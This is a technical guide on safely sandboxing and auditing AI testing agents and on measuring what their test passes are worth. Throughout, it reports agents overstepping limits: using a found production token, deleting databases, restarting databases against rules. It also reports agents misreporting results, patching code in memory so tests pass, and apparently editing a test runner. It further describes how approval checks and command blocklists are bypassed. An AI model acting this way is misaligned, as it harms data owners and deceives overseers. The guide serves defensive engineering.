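The table ranks seven barriers for the shop's testing agent, strongest first. The ranking is a judgement, and it assumes that the team has set up each barrier correctly.

| Barrier | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh environment for each run, which a server destroys afterwards | Lasting damage to anything inside it | Anything the agent can reach outside it |
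| Invented or cloned data | Loss of the real records | Leaks, if the clone holds real customers' details |
| Logins that work only on the test copy | A command sent to the production database by mistake | Other passwords that the agent finds |
| A blocked network | Real emails and charges, and the use of found passwords | Anything sent through an address on the allowed list |
| Product code that the agent can't write to during test runs | Undoing the new discount so that the $80 test passes | Changes to the tests, or to the program in memory |
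| A person's approval for destructive commands | Commands that the person recognizes as dangerous | Dangerous commands that look routine |
| Backups out of the agent's reach | Permanent loss of most data | Sent emails, leaked passwords and anything newer than the last backup |

A fresh environment protects production only if login and network restrictions keep the agent inside it. PocketOS's agent was working in staging, but it found a token that also worked on production. Before each run, a server can check these restrictions by trying to reach production and an outside website from inside the environment, and cancel the run if either attempt succeeds. This check would probably have found the open connection behind Anthropic's four incidents.

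A team can find out which permissions a login needs by removing them one at a time. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a system that does this for coding agents. The system runs a task with every requested permission, runs it again with one permission removed, and checks whether the second result still works. An agent that is refused an operation may find another way to do the task, so a refusal doesn't prove that the task needed the permission. The method only covers the tasks the team tries, and a permission that one test doesn't need may be necessary for another.

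Making the product code read-only prevents an agent from editing the discount function during a test run. It doesn't prevent a test from replacing the function in memory, as this line would:

```python
shop.price_to_pay = lambda order_total: 180
```

Every order now costs $180 until the run ends. The $200 test passes and the product's files are unchanged, so someone has to read the test file to find the problem.

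Backups need to be stored where the agent's login can't reach them, and a team needs to try restoring one to know whether it works. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Among the cases where the report showed whether the harm could be undone, 40% were at least partly unrecoverable. Git, the standard tool for recording a project's history, keeps that history in an ordinary folder inside the project. An agent that can delete the project can therefore also delete the history that many programmers rely on to undo mistakes.

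### Why people switch sandboxes off

On a programmer's own computer, a sandbox is a lighter substitute for a fresh environment. Zhong, Liao and colleagues compared six popular coding agents. Codex CLI and Cursor used a sandbox by default, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot had one that users had to turn on, and OpenCode had none.

In 41 of the 290 reports, the sandbox was poorly suited to the work. Some sandboxes blocked test suites and builds that needed files elsewhere on the computer. The tool then offered to rerun the failed command without the sandbox, and users who saw this offer repeatedly tended to disable the sandbox. Other sandboxes let the agent delete the project's own files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring.

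Lists of forbidden commands are easier to maintain but also easier to bypass. A list that blocks `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, doesn't block Python's `os.remove`, which also deletes files. Filters that checked a command's text but not its effect contributed to 52 of the reports.

Like other collections of incidents, these reports give no failure rate. The practical lesson is to make sure the whole test suite can run inside the sandbox before a testing agent starts work, because otherwise the first blocked test becomes a reason to turn the sandbox off.

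### Do people read what they approve?

Requiring a person to approve an agent's commands often fails to stop dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, though most requests are harmless. In a more direct test, 1,053 paid testers used the tool, and one request in each session displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

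Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an environment made for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual.

People did better in an independent browser game. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses 409,000 decisions from more than 40,000 plays. The average player missed a third of the threats, and 7% of players approved everything. But about 34% of the commands were threats, and players knew to expect some. Dangerous commands are much rarer in ordinary work, so people's attention there is probably closer to Anthropic's figure than to the game's.

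Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to make developers much more careful when they approve an agent's actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than the others. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that exceeded what the agent was supposed to do.

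Testing makes approval especially difficult, because a request to run a test doesn't show what the test will do. The threat that players missed most often in the game was `npm run analyze`, which runs whatever command the project's settings file stores under the name "analyze". The stored command sent data to an outside address, and 64.7% of players approved the request even though the game displayed that command just above it. Similarly, a request to run the shop's checkout test shows the programmer the test's name but not the database address inside it.

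People do refuse requests that are rare and easy to understand. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. A team can therefore require approval only for the few actions that matter. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing system whose agents can edit the user's project folders without asking, but need approval to write anywhere else in the user's home directory. This includes the agents' own settings, because an edit there could give them more permissions.

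Automatic checks can make some routine decisions, but they miss some unsafe actions. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) describes AmPermBench, a separate stress test of Anthropic's check on 253 state-changing actions. The stress test's main finding was that the check let unsafe actions through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

### Realism against safety: a payment service

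The more closely a test environment resembles production, the stronger the evidence a pass provides that the software will work there. But a closer copy also tends to hold more real customer data, working passwords and live connections to other companies.

A test on a small copy of a database can miss faults that appear at full size. PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026) gives an example from the open-source database Postgres. Deleting a table takes milliseconds on a trial copy with 128 rows, so the test would pass, but deleting a production table of 5.1 tebibytes can stall the standby, a second copy of the database that takes over if the main one fails. A full copy might expose the fault, but it would also contain all the table's data.

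One compromise is to copy the full table and replace names, addresses and card numbers with invented ones. This keeps the number of rows, but it can remove the unusual values, such as a surname with an apostrophe, that cause faults.

Suppose the shop's agent has to test the whole checkout. The shop runs its own code and database, but outside companies charge the cards, send the emails and deliver the goods.

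| Part of the checkout | What the test environment uses | Faults this could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Discount and checkout code | The exact version intended for production | Few, if the settings also match |
| Order database | The same software and table layout, with invented customers | Slow searches of large tables; odd values in old records |
| Card payments | A simulator that can't charge a real card | Lost replies, refused cards, new rules at the provider |
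| Confirmation emails | A mailbox that captures every message | Messages that real mail services reject |
| Deliveries | A simulator that records each request | Addresses that the delivery company can't read |
| Passwords | New ones, valid only here | An expired production password |

A payment simulator can hide expensive faults, such as charging a customer twice. Suppose the payment provider charges a customer's card $180, but its reply gets lost. The shop's software waits 30 seconds, treats the payment as failed and sends the request again. Unless both requests carry the same reference number and the provider recognizes it, the customer pays $360. A simulator that always replies instantly never triggers the second request, so the test passes even if the shop's software has this fault.

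The team can program the simulator to lose some replies, refuse some cards and send some confirmations twice, but this reproduces only the problems that somebody thought of. If the testing agent writes the simulator after reading the shop's code, and that code gets the provider's rules wrong, the simulator may repeat the error. Many providers offer their own test system, and running a few tests against it shows the team correct behaviour that neither the agent nor the shop's code has influenced.

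Using the provider's test system requires opening the network to one outside address. This exception is reasonable if the environment holds only the provider's test password, which can't be used to charge anyone.

### Comparing the system before and after a run

A test reports only on what its assertions check. To find side effects, the team has to compare the state of the whole environment before and after the run:

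1. List every place the run could write to, including database tables, files, outgoing messages and cloud resources such as servers and storage volumes.
2. Record the contents of each place. A checksum, a short code computed from the contents, is enough to detect a change.
3. Run the test and wait for any background jobs to finish.
4. Record everything again and list the differences.
5. Remove the differences that the test is permitted to make, and fail the run if any others remain.

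Here is how that might look for a test that places one $200 order and finds the correct total of $180 on the receipt.

| Place | Before | After | Permitted change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 500 rows | 501 rows | One new order for $180 | Permitted |
| Stock | 40 items | 39 items | One fewer | Permitted |
| Customers | 200 rows | 200 rows, one with different contents | None | Unexpected |
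| Captured emails | 0 | 1 | One, to the test customer | Permitted |
| Simulated charges | 0 | 2 | One, for $180 | Unexpected |
| Storage volumes | 2 | 3 | None | Unexpected |

The test passed, but the run changed a customer's record, charged the card twice and left behind a storage volume that the shop will have to pay for. Counting rows would not have revealed the change to the customer's record, because editing a record doesn't change the number of rows.

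The program that makes the comparison should have its own read-only login and run where the agent can't edit it. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the list of permitted changes either, because it could then make the run pass by adding the second charge to the list, just as it could by changing 80 to 72 in a test.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues built YoloFS, which holds all of an agent's file changes in a separate store, lists which files the agent added, altered, renamed or deleted, and applies the changes only when the user agrees. The agent can inspect and undo its own changes but can't approve them. Comparing versions with Git would miss files outside the project and files Git is set to ignore, which often contain passwords.

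Agents using YoloFS noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden harmful effect. In the other three, the agent took the change to be part of the job, but the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without YoloFS, and users had to respond to fewer requests.

Comparing a system's state before and after a run misses some problems. Reading a password changes nothing, so the comparison won't show a leak. It may also miss a run that deletes a table and rebuilds it, although on a live system customers would have seen errors in between.

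Limiting what an agent may change can also cause false alarms. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports 22 runs in which a system raised a false alarm when checking agents' actions against rules and lists of permitted recipients. In 15, the user had named the recipient only in free text, which the list didn't take into account. The other seven came from ambiguous rules. The shop's test would also raise a false alarm if a programmer mentioned in a pull request that large orders now also email the warehouse, but nobody added that email to the test's permitted changes.

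### PGAIBench: splitting the work between three roles

PGAIBench, which PostgresAI published in November 2026, tests whether models can safely administer a live database. The models worked on Postgres test clusters that other programs were using at the same time. Each cluster had a main database and a standby. Acting alone, the models harmed the live clusters 13 times.

Skill at the task didn't prevent harmful changes. Claude Fable 5.2 tied for the top score, but in all five repeats of one task it restarted the database despite an implied rule against doing so. Three of those runs broke the live main database. Grok 4.7 deleted indexes, which speed up searches, because the main database wasn't using them. But a second copy of the database was using them to handle customers' searches, and it slowed down badly.

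PostgresAI proposes dividing the work between three roles:

- The Analyst, a model, investigates a problem and proposes a change. It has no permission to write to the production database.
- The Auditor, a separate model, reviews the proposal and the results of a rehearsal on a clone. It can approve the change, reject it or send it back.
- The Actor is an ordinary program with fixed rules and no model. It rehearses each step on the clone and applies only the approved steps. Nothing else can write to production.

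The company then replayed 391 changes that models had made to the main databases. The rehearsal and the Auditor together blocked 12 of the 13 harmful changes and approved 377 of the other 378 (99.7%). Those 378 include changes that PostgresAI had not classified as either safe or harmful, so 99.7% isn't quite the approval rate for safe changes.

The result is promising but weaker than it looks. PostgresAI describes the replay as retrospective and in-sample, meaning that it tested the design on past cases, not new ones. The replay also included only 13 harmful changes. Even if these were independent, the 95% interval for the share blocked would run from about 64% to nearly 100%, and they are not independent because they include repeats of the same task.

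The choice of model for the Auditor also matters. GLM 5.3 approved a change after it finished quickly on a small cloned table, although the same change could have locked a large production table. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to irregular measurements from the clone and blocked almost every change.

Nikolay Samokhvalov, who wrote the article, also has a conflict of interest. He is chief executive of PostgresAI, which sells Postgres tools and advertises that it rehearses every change on a full copy of the customer's data, the approach its own benchmark favours.

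The tasks involved administering databases rather than testing software, but the separation would also work for a testing agent. A model could design a test without having a login that can change the system under test.

### Tests that have to run in production

Some faults exist only in production, such as an expired certificate or a wrong password for the payment provider. *Test Production Without Leaving a Mess* (2026), by the software consultancy Caimito Agile Life, recommends testing one or two essential customer journeys in production instead of running the whole suite. Each run creates a new, clearly marked account with a unique name and follows the same path as a customer. It then deletes the account through the product's own administrative tools and confirms that nothing remains. If it can't confirm this, the run fails and somebody investigates.

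The consultancy advises against borrowing a customer's account or keeping a permanent test account, which gradually collects settings that nobody remembers making.

The shop's sales reports and warehouse systems have to identify orders from the marked test account, or the company will count false revenue and ship real parcels. But if the checkout handles marked accounts differently, the test no longer covers the path that customers use. The shop can reduce this problem by using the mark only in the systems that run after payment.

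Few actions in production are fully reversible. A test can group its database changes in a transaction, which lets the database cancel them all together. Canceling the transaction won't recall an email or undo a charge made by an outside provider. An open transaction can also lock data that customers need, so it should have a short time limit. To test the payment, the shop can buy a cheap item with a company card and refund it, though the provider may keep its fee.

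Limits on spending and on how often a test runs should come from systems that the agent can't change. If the test buys a $5 item with a card that the bank limits to $20 a day, a faulty loop can make at most four purchases a day. The server that starts the test can also refuse to run it more than four times an hour. An instruction in the agent's prompt to "spend no more than $20" gives much weaker protection because the agent may not follow it, as when Replit's agent deleted a database during a code freeze.

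An agent can write a test and try it in staging without running it in production. After a person approves the script, an ordinary program can run it in production with fixed steps and assertions. The script can't adapt to page changes as an agent can, but on a live payment page that is probably an advantage, because a script stops if it can't find the expected button, while an agent may look for another one to press.

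## How can a team measure what an agent's pass is worth?

A team can put known faults into its software, run the agent's tests and count how many of the faults make a test fail. From that share and a rough estimate of how many changes are faulty, the team can estimate the chance that a change is broken even though it passed. The passes alone can't show this, because a pass looks the same whether the tests are strong or weak.

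### The chance that a passed change is faulty

The calculation needs three numbers:

- p is the share of changes that are faulty.
- s is the chance that the tests fail on a faulty change.
- f is the chance of a false alarm, in which the tests fail on a sound change.

A change that passes is either a faulty one that the tests missed, with probability p(1 − s), or a sound one that raised no false alarm, with probability (1 − p)(1 − f). The chance that a passed change is faulty is therefore:

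```text
p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]
```

Suppose 10% of the shop's changes are faulty and the tests wrongly fail 5% of the sound ones. Here is what happens to 1,000 changes under strong and weak tests.

| | s = 80% | s = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes that fail | 80 | 30 |
| Faulty changes that pass | 20 | 70 |
| Sound changes that fail | 45 | 45 |
| Sound changes that pass | 855 | 855 |
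| Share of passed changes that are faulty | 2.3% | 7.6% |

With no tests, 10% of the changes going into the product would be faulty, so the weak tests remove only about a quarter of the risk. They also pass more changes, 925 compared with 875, so a team that judged its agent by the pass rate would prefer them.

The false-alarm rate, f, has little effect on what a pass is worth but a large effect on what a failure is worth. With the strong tests, raising f from 5% to 20% increases the share of passes that are false only from 2.3% to 2.7%, but it cuts the share of failures that are real from 64% to 31%.

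The share of faulty changes matters a great deal. If an agent also writes the code and 30% of its changes are faulty, 8.3% of the passed changes are faulty even with the strong tests. Few teams know p, but they can estimate it from the share of all changes that fail, once they have measured s and f:

```text
p = (share of changes that fail − f) / (s − f)
```

In the strong-test example, 12.5% of changes fail, so the estimate comes out at the original 10%. The estimate is unreliable when s is close to f, because the tests then fail on sound changes almost as often as on faulty ones.

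### A trial with seeded faults

To measure s, a team needs changes it knows are faulty. Old bugs are a convenient source because someone has already worked out what was wrong and how to fix it.

1. Pick bugs from the project's history and restore each one on its own branch by undoing the fix. This gives a good build and a bad build that differ only in that bug.
2. Confirm by hand that the bug is back.
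3. Give the agent either build, in random order and without saying which, and have it test the software as it normally would.
4. Run the tests from each bad build on the matching good build as well. The agent has caught the bug if a test fails on the bad build for the expected reason and passes on the good one.
5. Count how often the agent's tests fail on the good builds it received. This gives f.

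The third step matters for agents that write new tests for every change. In real work, such an agent sees the faulty code and may copy the fault into its tests. If it writes all its tests from good builds, the trial measures only how well those tests catch later mistakes.

A team needs the good builds because an agent can get a high s by failing nearly every build. In *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), 12 models judged whether pieces of hardware-design code were correct, without running any tests. GPT-4.1 missed 1.8% of the bugs but rejected 58.8% of the correct designs. Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 3.5% of the bugs and rejected 1.8% of the correct designs. If one design in ten were faulty, about 16% of GPT-4.1's rejections would be right, compared with 86% of Haiku's.

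#### How many faults are enough

If the agent catches 52 of 60 seeded faults, the estimate of s is 87%, with a 95% interval of about 76% to 93%. For the shop in the example, that interval means between 0.8% and 2.7% of passed changes would be faulty. That range may be narrow enough for a discount page, but not for a payment system.

If the agent catches all 60 faults, its true miss rate could still be near 5%. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% would take about 300 faults with no misses. These figures assume that the faults are independent. Sixty faults from one module, or 20 faults tested three times each, provide less information.

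Agents also vary from run to run. *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (2026) reports an agent whose tests detected 36.9% of real bugs in one attempt and 53.4% in at least one of five attempts. A second agent, which also had a specification of the expected behaviour, detected 41.1% and 63.2%. The single-attempt figure is the relevant one for a team that runs its agent once per change. More than 94% of both agents' first attempts compiled and passed on the corrected code, so a team looking only at those passes could not have told that the tests missed most of the bugs.

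### Why the agent must not know which build it has

An agent that knows a build is faulty can keep looking until it finds something. It gets no such hint when it tests an ordinary change, so a trial that included the hint would overstate s. A branch name like "restore-discount-bug" is enough to reveal that the build has a fault.

The project's history can also reveal the fix, though less obviously. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that had to repair a security flaw. The agent searched the Git history, found an earlier commit with the same change as the real fix, and followed it almost line for line. The benchmark's standard set-up prevents this by deleting the history and starting a new one that contains only the faulty version.

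*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) measured how much such a leak can help by running eight models on 300 repair tasks before and after removing the later history. No model did better after the removal, and Claude Opus 4.7's success rate fell by 8 percentage points. These agents were repairing code, but a testing agent could use the same history to learn which behaviour to check.

If a bug comes from a well-known open-source project, the model may have seen its fix during training. Recent bugs from a company's private code mostly avoid this problem. The team should also keep its collection of faults away from the agent between trials, as it would with held-out tests.

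### One vendor's trial

*Before You Scale AI-Written Testing*, published in August 2026 by a vendor of test-management software, reports a small trial of this kind on the vendor's own product. The trial compared the tests an agent wrote from detailed specifications with those it wrote from one-line criteria, to see whether the detail made them better. The vendor reviewed more than 200 fixed bugs, shortlisted 15 and found two it could use. For about half of the candidates it tried, undoing the fix did not change the product's behaviour, so it is important to check by hand that the bug is back.

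The agent worked from one of two descriptions of the expected behaviour, with or without access to the source code. The first bug broke two required behaviours and the second broke one.

| What the agent received | First bug | Second bug | Unknown real bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code and full specifications | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 2 |
| Source code and one-line criteria | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 |
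| Full specifications only | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 |
| One-line criteria only | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 |

For the first bug, the specification sent the agent to the wrong place, although the vendor had expected the specifications to help. The bug corrupted what people saw on the screen but not the machine-readable output, and the specification directed the agent to a route that included the machine-readable output. In all four sessions that used this specification, the agent's tests had the same blind spot, even though they looked professional and passed on the good build.

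The scores count required behaviours instead of test scripts, because one set-up had produced 20 scripts and another had produced five for the same five behaviours. Counting scripts would have made the first set-up look four times as thorough.

In an earlier pilot, 12 scripts failed because the product needed an undocumented set-up step. A team that ran the scripts only on the bad build could have mistaken those failures for 12 detected bugs.

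The vendor also looked for test tampering and saw none in the 14 of 18 sessions where the agent could have changed a test merely to make it pass. The vendor's instructions asked the agent for a justified verdict instead of a pass, and let it leave a test failing if the product was wrong. This is encouraging, but no cases in 14 sessions is compatible with a tampering rate of up to about 19%.

The trial covered one product and one model, with one main run for each combination, and the person who prepared the requirements knew about the bugs. It shows how a specification can cause every test written from it to miss a fault, but two bugs are far too few to estimate s.

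### Are seeded faults easier to catch than real ones?

Seeded faults are probably easier to catch than real bugs, especially if a tool or a model makes them. In Mahmud's study, 12 models reviewed the same 42 hardware designs with real bugs and with mutants. They missed the real bug in 28 of 504 reviews (5.6%) and the mutant in 9 of 504 (1.8%). If the same were true of tests, a team that relied on mutants would underestimate its miss rate by a factor of about three.

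Mahmud suggests that a mutant changes one visible symbol, while a real bug sits in code that a model generated to look right. *BugPilot* (2025) likewise reports that bugs inserted on purpose are usually much simpler than real ones. Its researchers got harder bugs by having an agent add a feature and keeping the cases where it accidentally broke something. A team whose agents write most of its code could collect bugs the same way.

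Such faults may also be more representative. Earlier research found that tests that catch mutants also tend to catch people's mistakes, but Hamidi and colleagues conclude from their experiments that this does not hold for language models' mistakes. An agent that misreads the discount rule while writing the code may misread it again while writing the tests, and a mutant can't reproduce this repeated error.

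Bugs from a project's history are real, but they include only those that somebody noticed and thought worth fixing. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,457 bugs that maintainers of 20 open-source projects fixed in the 18 months from the start of 2025. Ten models then searched the code as it stood at the start of that period, without the later history. The best run found 20.8% of the bugs.

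Most of the agents' other findings were real too. A panel of models confirmed 84% of the sampled findings that matched none of the 2,457 bugs, and the researchers' own grading agreed with the panel on 93% of the findings they could compare. Errors such as wrong arithmetic and comparisons accounted for 19% of the agents' findings and 10% of the maintainers' fixes, while missing support for some kind of input accounted for 8% of the findings and 18% of the fixes.

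These agents searched for bugs and did not have to write tests, but the result affects how a team should choose the faults it uses to score an agent. Scoring only on old bugs may underrate an agent that finds other real problems. If a model invents the bugs, the score may be too high, because Paina and colleagues found that agents tend to report the same kinds of bugs as each other. A team can use both kinds and report the two scores separately.

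The choice of bugs can also change what the score means. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) used 250 old bugs from the software that surrounds AI agents, all missed by the projects' existing tests. The best test generator caught 43 (17.2%), and the best competing method caught 2. These results measure what new tests add to an existing suite, but to estimate s, a team needs the share of faults that the old and new tests catch together.

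### Meta's tests that are meant to fail

In *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025), Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta call keeping only passing tests the "Regression Only Trap". They distinguish a hardening test, which passes now and guards against future mistakes, from a catching test, which detects a fault in the change under review.

Meta reversed the usual rule and looked for generated tests that fail. In their January 2026 paper, Becker and colleagues describe a system that runs overnight on changes which a separate model has flagged as risky. Their intent-aware method works like this:

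1. A model infers what the programmer meant to do from the code, title and summary of the change.
2. It lists ways in which the change could go wrong. For the shop's lower discount threshold, one risk is that large orders lose their discount.
3. It makes a mutant of the old code for each risk.
4. It writes tests that should pass on the old code and fail on the mutant.
5. The system runs those tests on the real change. Any that fail are candidates for a real bug.

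A candidate test can't enter the test suite with the change, because it fails on that change. Either the programmer fixes the change or Meta discards the test. Meta (2026) presents this as an advantage, since nobody has to maintain the tests afterwards.

The old version of the code is the oracle here, so the method can't find a fault that was already there.

Becker and colleagues compared several methods, using 22,126 generated tests.

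| Method | Tests | Candidates | Share of tests | Share of changes with a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing tests left over from ordinary generation | 13,001 | 29 | 0.2% | Not reported |
| Hardening tests, any that pass on the old code | 4,499 | 89 | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Hardening tests that must add coverage | 1,440 | 14 | 0.9% | Not reported |
| Hardening tests aimed at mutants | 754 | 6 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
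| Tests that treat the change itself as a mutant | 1,621 | 41 | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Intent-aware tests | 811 | 52 | 6.4% | 7.9% |

The paper's headline result is that methods that use the change find about four times as many candidates as hardening tests. That ratio applies to hardening tests that must add coverage or catch a mutant. Compared with the simplest hardening tests, these methods find closer to twice as many.

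#### What the failures cost

Most candidates were false alarms, because changes are supposed to alter behaviour. Meta filtered them with the automatic assessors that cut human review by about 70%. One rule rejects failures caused by a broken test runner. Another raises a candidate's score if a yes-or-no value has flipped although nobody edited the code that sets it. The language models among the assessors identified false alarms with over 98% precision, but Becker and colleagues point out that calling every candidate a false alarm would be almost as precise.

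Meta asked 41 engineers about a candidate. Eight confirmed a fault, and four of the faults were serious. (The count is seven in one passage of the paper, but the abstract and the reported rate of 19.5% both match eight.) With so few cases, the 95% interval for that rate is about 10% to 34%.

That leaves about four false alarms for every real fault. Each false alarm took the engineer only a few minutes, but a question about the order of items in a large data structure would have taken far longer to answer. Meta's scoring therefore favours failures that an engineer can dismiss quickly.

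Those few minutes don't include the earlier work. Meta's staff examined 600 candidates by hand to develop the filters, and people still chose which candidates to send to engineers. Without that selection, engineers would have received many more false alarms.

Reported figures for other generators are much better. *Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration for Unit Test Generation via Human-Testing-Inspired Workflows* (2026) describes a system that keeps a failing test if it classifies the test as valid. The researchers confirmed that 154 of 167 such tests (92%) revealed real bugs, but they made that judgement themselves, whereas Meta asked engineers about the intended behaviour.

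Meta's trial measured how often a reported failure was real, but not how often a pass was wrong, because nobody counted the faulty changes that produced no candidate. To find s for this system, Meta would have to insert known faults into some changes and count how many reached an engineer.

### What each measure misses

Teams already collect other numbers about their tests, some of which cost much less than a trial.

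| Measure | What it counts | What it misses | When the result arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Code that the tests run | Wrong or missing assertions, and requirements that nobody coded | After every run |
| Mutation score | Small artificial faults that the tests catch | Misread requirements and faults already in the code | After many reruns of the tests |
| Seeded old bugs | Known real faults that the tests catch | New kinds of fault and bugs that nobody noticed | After a trial |
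| Escaped faults | Faults that users run into and report | Faults that users don't notice, don't report or haven't met yet | Weeks to years later |

Coverage and mutation scores are more useful for choosing a model than for judging a pass. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 models write 101,123 tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. When the models worked from the corrected code, those with higher average scores tended to catch more real bugs. The correlation, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, was 0.86 for both the mutation score and branch coverage (the share of the code's yes-or-no decisions that the tests try both ways).

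Among test suites by the same model, the correlations were weak. When the models worked from the faulty code, coverage was a poor predictor of whether the tests would find the bug, even in comparisons between models. Mutation testing didn't apply there because it starts from passing tests, which excludes any test that has exposed the bug. The comparison between models uses 13 data points and models from 2025, but the result for faulty code agrees with the experiments on fault-enforcing tests.

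Mutation scores also have a practical ceiling. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) cites estimates that 5% to 20% of mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no correct test can catch them. The paper also describes giving a model the existing tests and asking it for a fault they would miss. This produced up to seven times as many confirmed faults as showing the model only the code. These faults help find gaps in the tests, but a team can't use them to measure s, because the model was asked for faults that the tests would miss.

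Leith's historical-revert scores of about 97% for agent-written tests can't be used in place of s either, because each test was tried only against the change it came with.

Escaped faults are the only measure in the table that comes directly from users' experience. In principle, a team can estimate s by dividing the number of real faults its tests caught by the total number it knows about. If the tests caught 80 faults in a period and users later reported 20 more, s appears to be 80%.

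But faults take years to surface. Paina and colleagues estimate that maintainers would fix between 7,200 and 9,400 of the bugs in their 20 projects within ten years, so the 2,457 fixed in the first 18 months are roughly a third or less of that total. If the shop's 20 reports were also a third of the total, 60 faults would have escaped, and s would be 57%. That would raise the share of passed changes that are faulty in the earlier example from 2.3% to 4.8%.

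A team can use each escaped fault to improve its next trial. While a programmer is fixing the fault, the main branch still contains it, so the team has one build with the fault and one without, and doesn't need to search the history for them. Running the new test on both builds takes one extra run, and the team can then add the fault to its collection of seeded faults.

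## What should an audit of agent-run testing examine?

An audit should examine whether someone who was not present can establish what the agent tested, on which version of the software, under whose instructions and with what result. It checks whether the passes happened as reported, which is a more basic question than how many faults the tests catch, the quantity measured by a trial with seeded faults.

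### What the record should contain

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging an agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, and protecting the log against tampering. This advice is for agents of every kind, and an auditor of test runs also needs details that a general log may leave out, such as which tests the agent skipped.

| Item | What to keep | What an auditor can't settle without it |
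|---|---|---|
| Code version | The exact commit that the tests ran on | Whether the pass belongs to the code that the shop released |
| Test version | Test files, expected results and test settings | Whether the $80 test expected 80 or 72 at the time |
| Environment | System image, database contents and settings | Whether the pass depended on leftover data |
| Model and instructions | Model version, prompts, instruction files and permitted tools | Whether the agent had orders to make every test pass |
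| Commands | Every command, with its time and any approval | Whether the agent ran the tests, and what else it ran |
| Raw output | All of it, unfiltered | Whether the agent left out an error |
| Test list | Names of the tests that ran, skipped tests and deleted tests | Whether a failing test disappeared |
| Assertion changes | Old line, new line, reason and approver | Whether an edit corrected a test or weakened it |

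Git computes each commit's identifier from its contents, so an auditor can confirm that the tested code and the released code are identical by comparing identifiers. Hosted models are harder to verify because a vendor may change a model without changing its name.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that shows why the output has to be complete. An agent ran Biome, a tool that checks code for errors, but kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked". It then reported "All clean." The line it kept showed that Biome had examined 236 files, but Biome can print that line even when it finds errors. A later check found a formatting error.

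### Why the agent's summary is not evidence

Yang and colleagues also examined 435 work reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%). The reports covered coding work in general, so 37% is not the rate at which agents misreport test results.

Many of the false claims in the study accompanied real work. In one case, an agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The health check result was real, but it came from an older commit, and the new version had not started yet. An auditor could catch this only with a record that ties each result to a code version.

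*AgentSWE* (2026) describes a similar mistake by GPT-5.6 Sol. The model reported that its final program produced the required output in both development cases, but the final file differed from every version the model had run.

Cruder misreporting seems to be less common. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) compared agents' final messages with their command logs in 14 set-ups, with 18 runs each. It counted runs in which the agent claimed that tests passed without running any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and reported almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these things in five runs and Claude Code in two, while most set-ups never did. The tasks were small, and a rare behavior could easily fail to appear in 18 runs.

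Even an honest summary may describe a test that shows little about whether the software works. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to a project in stages, agents often stopped once their own tests passed. Only 52.7% of the stages that ended this way passed the hidden tests. In groups of comparable stages, the success rate was 52.9% when the agent's last test had passed and 47.9% when it had failed, so the agent's own result was a very weak predictor of success.

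### A runner the agent can't write to

The verdict should come from a test runner that the agent cannot change. The runner is the program that starts the tests and records their results, so an agent that can edit it can produce a pass without changing the tests or the product. Qwen-Turbo seems to have tried this in some of its training runs.

A team can keep the two apart as follows:

1. The agent submits a commit, and has no access to anything that happens afterwards.
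2. A separate server copies the commit into a fresh environment.
3. The server starts its own copy of the runner, with settings that the agent can't edit.
4. The server sends the full output to storage where the agent can't change or delete it.
5. The server signs the result with a key that the agent can't use.

The third step is harder than it looks, because tests are programs and can interfere with the runner. Pytest, for example, loads a project's `conftest.py` file, which can change how pytest reports a result. The server should use an approved copy of such files, or hold the run until a person has reviewed any changes to them.

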